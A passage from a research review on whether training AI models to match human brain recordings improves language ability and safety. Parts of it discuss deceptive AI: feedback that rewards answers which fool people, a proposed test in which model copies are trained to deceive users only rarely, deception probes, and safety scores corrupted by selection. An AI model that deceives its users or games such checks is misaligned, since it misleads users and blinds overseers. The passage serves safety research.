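The brain-preserving model can't rule this out. It is trained with permuted recordings, from which the brain output can predict almost nothing, so the training removes almost no information. This controls for the extra training text and for any general disturbance from the reversed gradient. But the two models differ in how much linguistic information the training removes and in whether that information comes from a brain. Permuting individual fMRI images also destroys the signal's slow changes, which shifting the recordings in time would have preserved.

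Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same gradient reversal against artificial recordings that contain linguistic information but no brain activity. They could build these from word rate, static word meanings and grammatical labels, and match the number of voxels, noise level and slow timing of the real recordings. Before training, the model would have to predict both kinds of recording equally well, and training would have to reduce its accuracy on both by the same amount. If the model's Holmes score then fell as much with the artificial recordings as with the real ones, the loss of shared information would be enough to explain the result. If it fell clearly more with the real ones, the brain data would be contributing something those features don't capture.

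A second test would subtract the known linguistic properties from the real recordings before the gradient reversal. If performance on the language tasks still fell, those properties could not explain the drop, though other linguistic properties might. Gradient reversal could also target the activity of an unrelated language model. If removing information about that activity lowered performance as much, the argument for necessity would apply equally to similarity with that model.

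Language-model studies that don't use brain data already apply stricter controls when removing information. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) manipulates the direction in a model's activity that determines which language it writes in, and compares the effects with those of random changes of the same size. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) removes features that seem to signal grammatical errors and compares the effects with those of removing the same number of random features. It also requires the removal to affect ungrammatical sentences while leaving grammatical ones largely unaffected. A similar requirement would help with brain data, because a model that gets worse at everything has probably suffered general damage.

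Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a control with brain data in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*. They studied three models that process video, sound and text together. In each model, they used fMRI recordings to find the features most closely related to brain responses, then set those features to zero. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from zeroing an equal number of other features with similar activation.

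In Qwen3-Omni, zeroing 98 brain-related features lowered accuracy on OmniBench, a set of questions about images and sound, from 61.3% to 51.7%. Zeroing the control features lowered it by only about half a point. Over five benchmarks together, zeroing the brain-related features lowered accuracy by 1.7 points more than zeroing the controls. In the other two models, this difference was close to zero. Those two are weak tests, though, because zeroing their brain-related features lowered the brain-prediction correlation by only 0.001 and 0.003 more than zeroing the controls did, compared with 0.010 in Qwen3-Omni.

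Removing an arbitrary set of 98 features is unlikely to cause a drop as large as the one in Qwen3-Omni. But the control wasn't perfect, since the features for two of the seven brain networks had no adequately matched counterparts. It also matched features by how active they are, not by how useful they are. A feature that responds to speech will help both to predict brain activity and to answer questions about a recording of someone talking. A stricter control would remove features that carry as much information about the speech and the scene but do little to predict brain activity.

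## Proposals to make AI safer with brain recordings

Some researchers hope that similarity to the brain will make AI models safer as well as better at language. Merlin and Toneva mention this hope as a reason to study brain alignment, but their experiments measure only brain scores and language skills. They cite *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap that reviews how neuroscience might contribute to AI safety and openly discusses the obstacles.

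### Why a brain-like model might be safer

People cope fairly well with unfamiliar situations, work out what others mean from incomplete instructions, and cooperate. Mineault and colleagues attribute these abilities to the brain's architecture and how it learns, and hope to transfer some of them to AI.

AI models learn mostly from what people produce, such as text, labels and ratings. But a model can reproduce human behaviour through a shortcut that works only in familiar situations. For example, a driving model trained on human drivers might learn to brake at crossings instead of for pedestrians. It would match the drivers until someone stepped into the road elsewhere. If the drivers' brain activity shows that they respond to the pedestrian, training the model to match that activity might rule out the shortcut.

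### Robust perception under ideal conditions

The roadmap proposes using neural data as a regulariser for vision models, as in the robustness experiments described earlier. Mineault and colleagues tested how well this could work with perfect recordings. They used a small artificial network as the "teacher" in place of a brain, because it could supply unlimited data without noise. Adversarial training had already made this teacher robust. A second network learned to classify simple one-dimensional patterns, either from the teacher's labels alone or by also matching the teacher's internal similarity tables.

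With the smallest training set, accuracy under attack was 45% with labels alone, 62% with matching and 68% with adversarial training. Combining matching with adversarial training improved on adversarial training alone by at most 1%. The researchers estimate that adversarial training alone would need about twice the computation to gain as much, so even this small improvement could be useful.

In a similar test on small photographs, the benefit of matching the teacher's activity shrank and then disappeared as the researchers added noise to that activity. Real recordings are noisy, so Mineault and colleagues suggest using a model's predictions of the recordings, which are cleaner, as Li and colleagues did. Mineault and colleagues also criticise earlier studies for comparing brain-trained networks mostly with ordinary networks rather than adversarially trained ones. They see limited scope for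 using neural data directly to make networks robust, and are more hopeful that understanding the brain will inspire new methods.

### Recordings as process supervision

Process supervision means training a model on how a person reached an answer as well as on the answer. In mathematics, a teacher can mark each line of a solution, but people find it much harder to write down the steps behind a moral judgement or a split-second reaction while driving. Mineault and colleagues suggest that brain recordings could supply some of this information. They also hope the recordings can capture states that a person's behaviour may hide, such as intent, malice or distrust.

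The simplest proposal is brain-tuning, which researchers have already tried with speech models. Mineault and colleagues also suggest training a language model to generate hidden "brain tokens" that represent a person's brain activity as they work on a problem, and to base its answer on those tokens. Similarly, a game-playing program could learn to spend more time searching the moves that players' brain activity suggests they considered.

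*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) gives a general argument for such methods. Everything a person writes or says originates in brain activity, so a recording may contain information that never appears in the person's behaviour. Donoso proposes saving scarce recordings for the most valuable training steps, such as learning human preferences or reasoning. The premise is plausible, but the additional information also includes wandering attention and many other things that wouldn't help a model. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether the useful part is large enough to matter.

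Brain recordings also cost more than behavioural data. Mineault and colleagues argue that they are worth collecting only if they provide information that behaviour can't, or more information for the same money. They cite estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second and many other kinds of behaviour at most 10. In their survey of brain–computer interfaces, the highest rates were 13.3 bits per second for electrodes inside the brain and 7.0 for fMRI, which is expensive to run. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the scalp, reached 0.078. At that rate, a yes-or-no judgement takes about 13 seconds, much longer than pressing a button.

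These rates measure how quickly a computer can work out what someone is seeing or trying to write. They don't measure how much a recording reveals about the person's reasoning, which process supervision needs. Because the recordings are noisy, Mineault and colleagues recommend collecting at least tens of hours per person, and ideally hundreds.

### Brain signals as feedback

Other researchers use brain signals in place of ratings. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) relates fNIRS signals to how well an AI agent is performing, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses them to help train a robot. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), a classifier estimates from EEG whether a user is satisfied with a generated image, and the system adapts to that estimate. The system is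 meant mainly for people who have difficulty speaking or moving.

These signals reflect a person's reaction to a result, not how the person would have produced it. Like ordinary ratings, they can therefore favor an answer because it has fooled the person. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, recorded EEG from 27 people who judged whether AI-generated descriptions of images were correct. Their brains responded differently to errors they missed than to errors they caught. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the missed errors did not trigger the brain's usual fact-checking process. A classifier might still find a weaker trace of the missed errors, but this result gives little reason to expect that brain signals can reveal falsehoods the person hasn't noticed.

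### Copying the brain's objectives

Mineault and colleagues also consider finding out what the brain is optimised for and building the useful parts into AI. Hunger, for example, fades as a person eats. An AI system whose rewards faded similarly would have less reason to pursue one goal without limit, as in the thought experiment about an AI that turns the world into paperclips.

Researchers could identify such objectives by training networks on different tasks and seeing which network best matches the brain. But when Mineault and colleagues plotted visual brain scores on nine datasets, the scores had barely changed in six years. They suggest that the models may be too similar, and that the scores may be too noisy or too insensitive to tell objectives apart. Researchers also can't tell which objective to copy when very different ones score equally well, as next-word prediction and translation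 between German and English did in Antonello and Huth's comparison.

### Has anyone tested a safety outcome?

In 2024, Mineault and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to see a clear demonstration" of fine-tuning on brain data that was directly relevant to AI safety. This still seems to be true for language models. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether training on brain recordings makes a model more honest, less willing to help with harmful requests or better at moral judgement. Vision is a partial exception, because Mineault and colleagues count robustness to adversarial attacks as part of safety.

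The most relevant experiment is older and found no benefit. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained several small language models on fMRI recordings and on the everyday-morality questions in the ETHICS benchmark. The recordings came from people who read about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated how wrong each one was. The table compares average results for three of the models.

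| Model | Brain score before training | Brain score after ETHICS and fMRI | Accuracy after ETHICS only | Accuracy after ETHICS and fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 | 59.2% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 | 79.0% | 80.6% |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 0.271 | 0.273 | 64.1% | 52.9% |

Accuracy varied so much between training runs that none of these differences is convincing. More importantly, training on the recordings didn't significantly raise the brain scores, so the experiment couldn't test whether a model that represents moral situations more as people do also judges them better. Mineault and colleagues suspect there was too little data. Even a clear gain on ETHICS wouldn't show that a model would avoid doing what it knows people consider wrong.

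Policzer, Braunstein and Toneva (2025), in *The One Where They Brain-Tune for Social Cognition*, had more success with a related skill. They tuned an audio-video model on recordings of six people who watched three seasons of *Friends*, about 28 hours. They targeted the superior temporal sulcus, a brain region that helps people interpret social interactions. The tuned models matched this region better and became better at detecting sarcasm in sitcoms, even with clips from *Friends* removed. They did not improve at recognising emotion or sentiment in YouTube videos.

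Extra training on the same episodes doesn't explain the gain, because Policzer and colleagues controlled for it. However, they didn't test mismatched recordings. The failure on YouTube videos is a bad sign for safety, because a safety benefit has to carry over to unfamiliar situations. A model could also use the ability to recognise sarcasm to understand people's instructions or to manipulate them.

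### Shared concepts and shared goals

Another argument is that brain-like models would be easier to inspect. For example, an overseer might want to know whether a model is about to deceive someone. If the model's concepts resemble ours, it may have an internal representation of "this person will believe something false" that the overseer could look for, whereas a model with very different concepts may have nothing that corresponds to that idea. Safety researchers use the term "ontology identification" for the problem of matching human concepts to a model's own.

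Shared concepts would also help AI systems interpret instructions. Mineault and colleagues warn that a system without a human-like grasp of causes, context or social norms may misinterpret requests in unfamiliar situations.

Brain recordings might also help locate concepts inside a language model. *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025) derives directions from MEG recordings of 12 people listening to stories, then uses them to read and steer a model's internal states. The directions stay fixed and aren't used as a training reward, so training doesn't push the model to imitate them.

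However, a high brain score is weak evidence that a model shares any particular concept with people. Cloos and colleagues showed that artificial activity can match a brain area almost perfectly and still lack a variable that the task depends on. Deception probably accounts for very little of the variation in recordings of people listening to stories, so a model could score well whether or not it represents deception as people do. Researchers can also look for deception in a model without brain recordings, by training a probe on text labelled as honest or deceptive. To be useful, a direction derived from brain recordings would have to work better than that probe, at least on new kinds of deception.

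A model that shares human concepts may not share human goals. A fraudster and a fraud investigator both understand fraud and can work out what the victim believes. Their brains may represent a story about fraud in much the same way. Shared concepts could help an overseer understand a model's plans, but those plans could still be harmful.

Some features of human brains are also unsafe to copy. Mineault and colleagues point out that people wage war, favour their own groups and often fail to cooperate, so they recommend copying selected features, such as robust perception, cooperation and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others are thinking), and leaving out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy.

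This selection may be hard to make because good and bad behaviour can rely on the same abilities. A liar, for example, also needs theory of mind. Mineault and colleagues suggest collecting recordings during games that include poker and Diplomacy, in which players often gain by bluffing or breaking promises. These recordings could help researchers study deception, but a model trained to imitate all of the players' brain activity might become better at deceiving people.

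### Safety checks and safety training need different evidence

A developer could use brain scores as a safety check by treating a low score or a sudden drop as a warning. For this to work, the score would have to predict unsafe behaviour among models of similar ability, and do so better than cheaper tests. Researchers could test this by training some copies of a model to deceive users only in rare circumstances. On ordinary stories, the deceptive copies might process the text almost exactly as the honest ones do and get nearly the same brain score. A useful check would have to tell them apart, probably using recordings of people thinking about honesty and deception. It would also have to keep working after developers began selecting models by their scores, which can make the scores a less reliable measure of safety (Goodhart's law).

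Proposals to make models safer by training them on brain recordings need evidence that the training changes behaviour. Researchers would have to show, for example, that a brain-tuned model lies less or refuses more harmful requests, without also refusing harmless ones. They should test this in unfamiliar situations and against people trying to get around the model's safeguards. The comparison should include the original model, a model trained on mismatched recordings, and one trained on ratings or written explanations that cost as much to collect as the brain data. If the last model did equally well, the recordings would have added nothing that people couldn't have provided through ratings or explanations.

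The brain score can't also serve as the safety check for a model trained this way, so the developer would need another one.

### Consent and control of the recordings

*Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) examines where developers get the data for brain foundation models, which are general-purpose systems trained on recordings from many people and devices. Developers combine public medical and research archives with data from commercial devices. One archive, from Temple University Hospital, contains EEG recordings of more than 14,000 patients collected in the early 2000s. Developers have used it to train several leading models, and the company Emotiv has combined it with its own data. Those patients could hardly have foreseen this use, so we can't assume they agreed to it.

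Removing names from brain recordings doesn't fully protect people, because brain activity can identify a person much as a fingerprint does. A company that holds a customer's headband recordings might be able to infer that the same person once took part in an epilepsy study. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on smaller models trained on brain data, but not yet on brain foundation models. Many companies that sell brain-recording devices reserve the right to share anonymised recordings, and some can keep the data after a customer deletes their account.

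Hanley and colleagues warn that using brain data to improve AI in general will increase the incentive to collect it. They suggest moving from rules based on ownership and copyright towards stewardship, dignity and collective governance. Safety research would make these questions more pressing, because researchers need many hours of recordings from each person and want to capture states such as malice and distrust, which people may especially want to keep private. A laboratory can delete a volunteer's recordings on request, but removing their influence from a model already trained on them is much harder.
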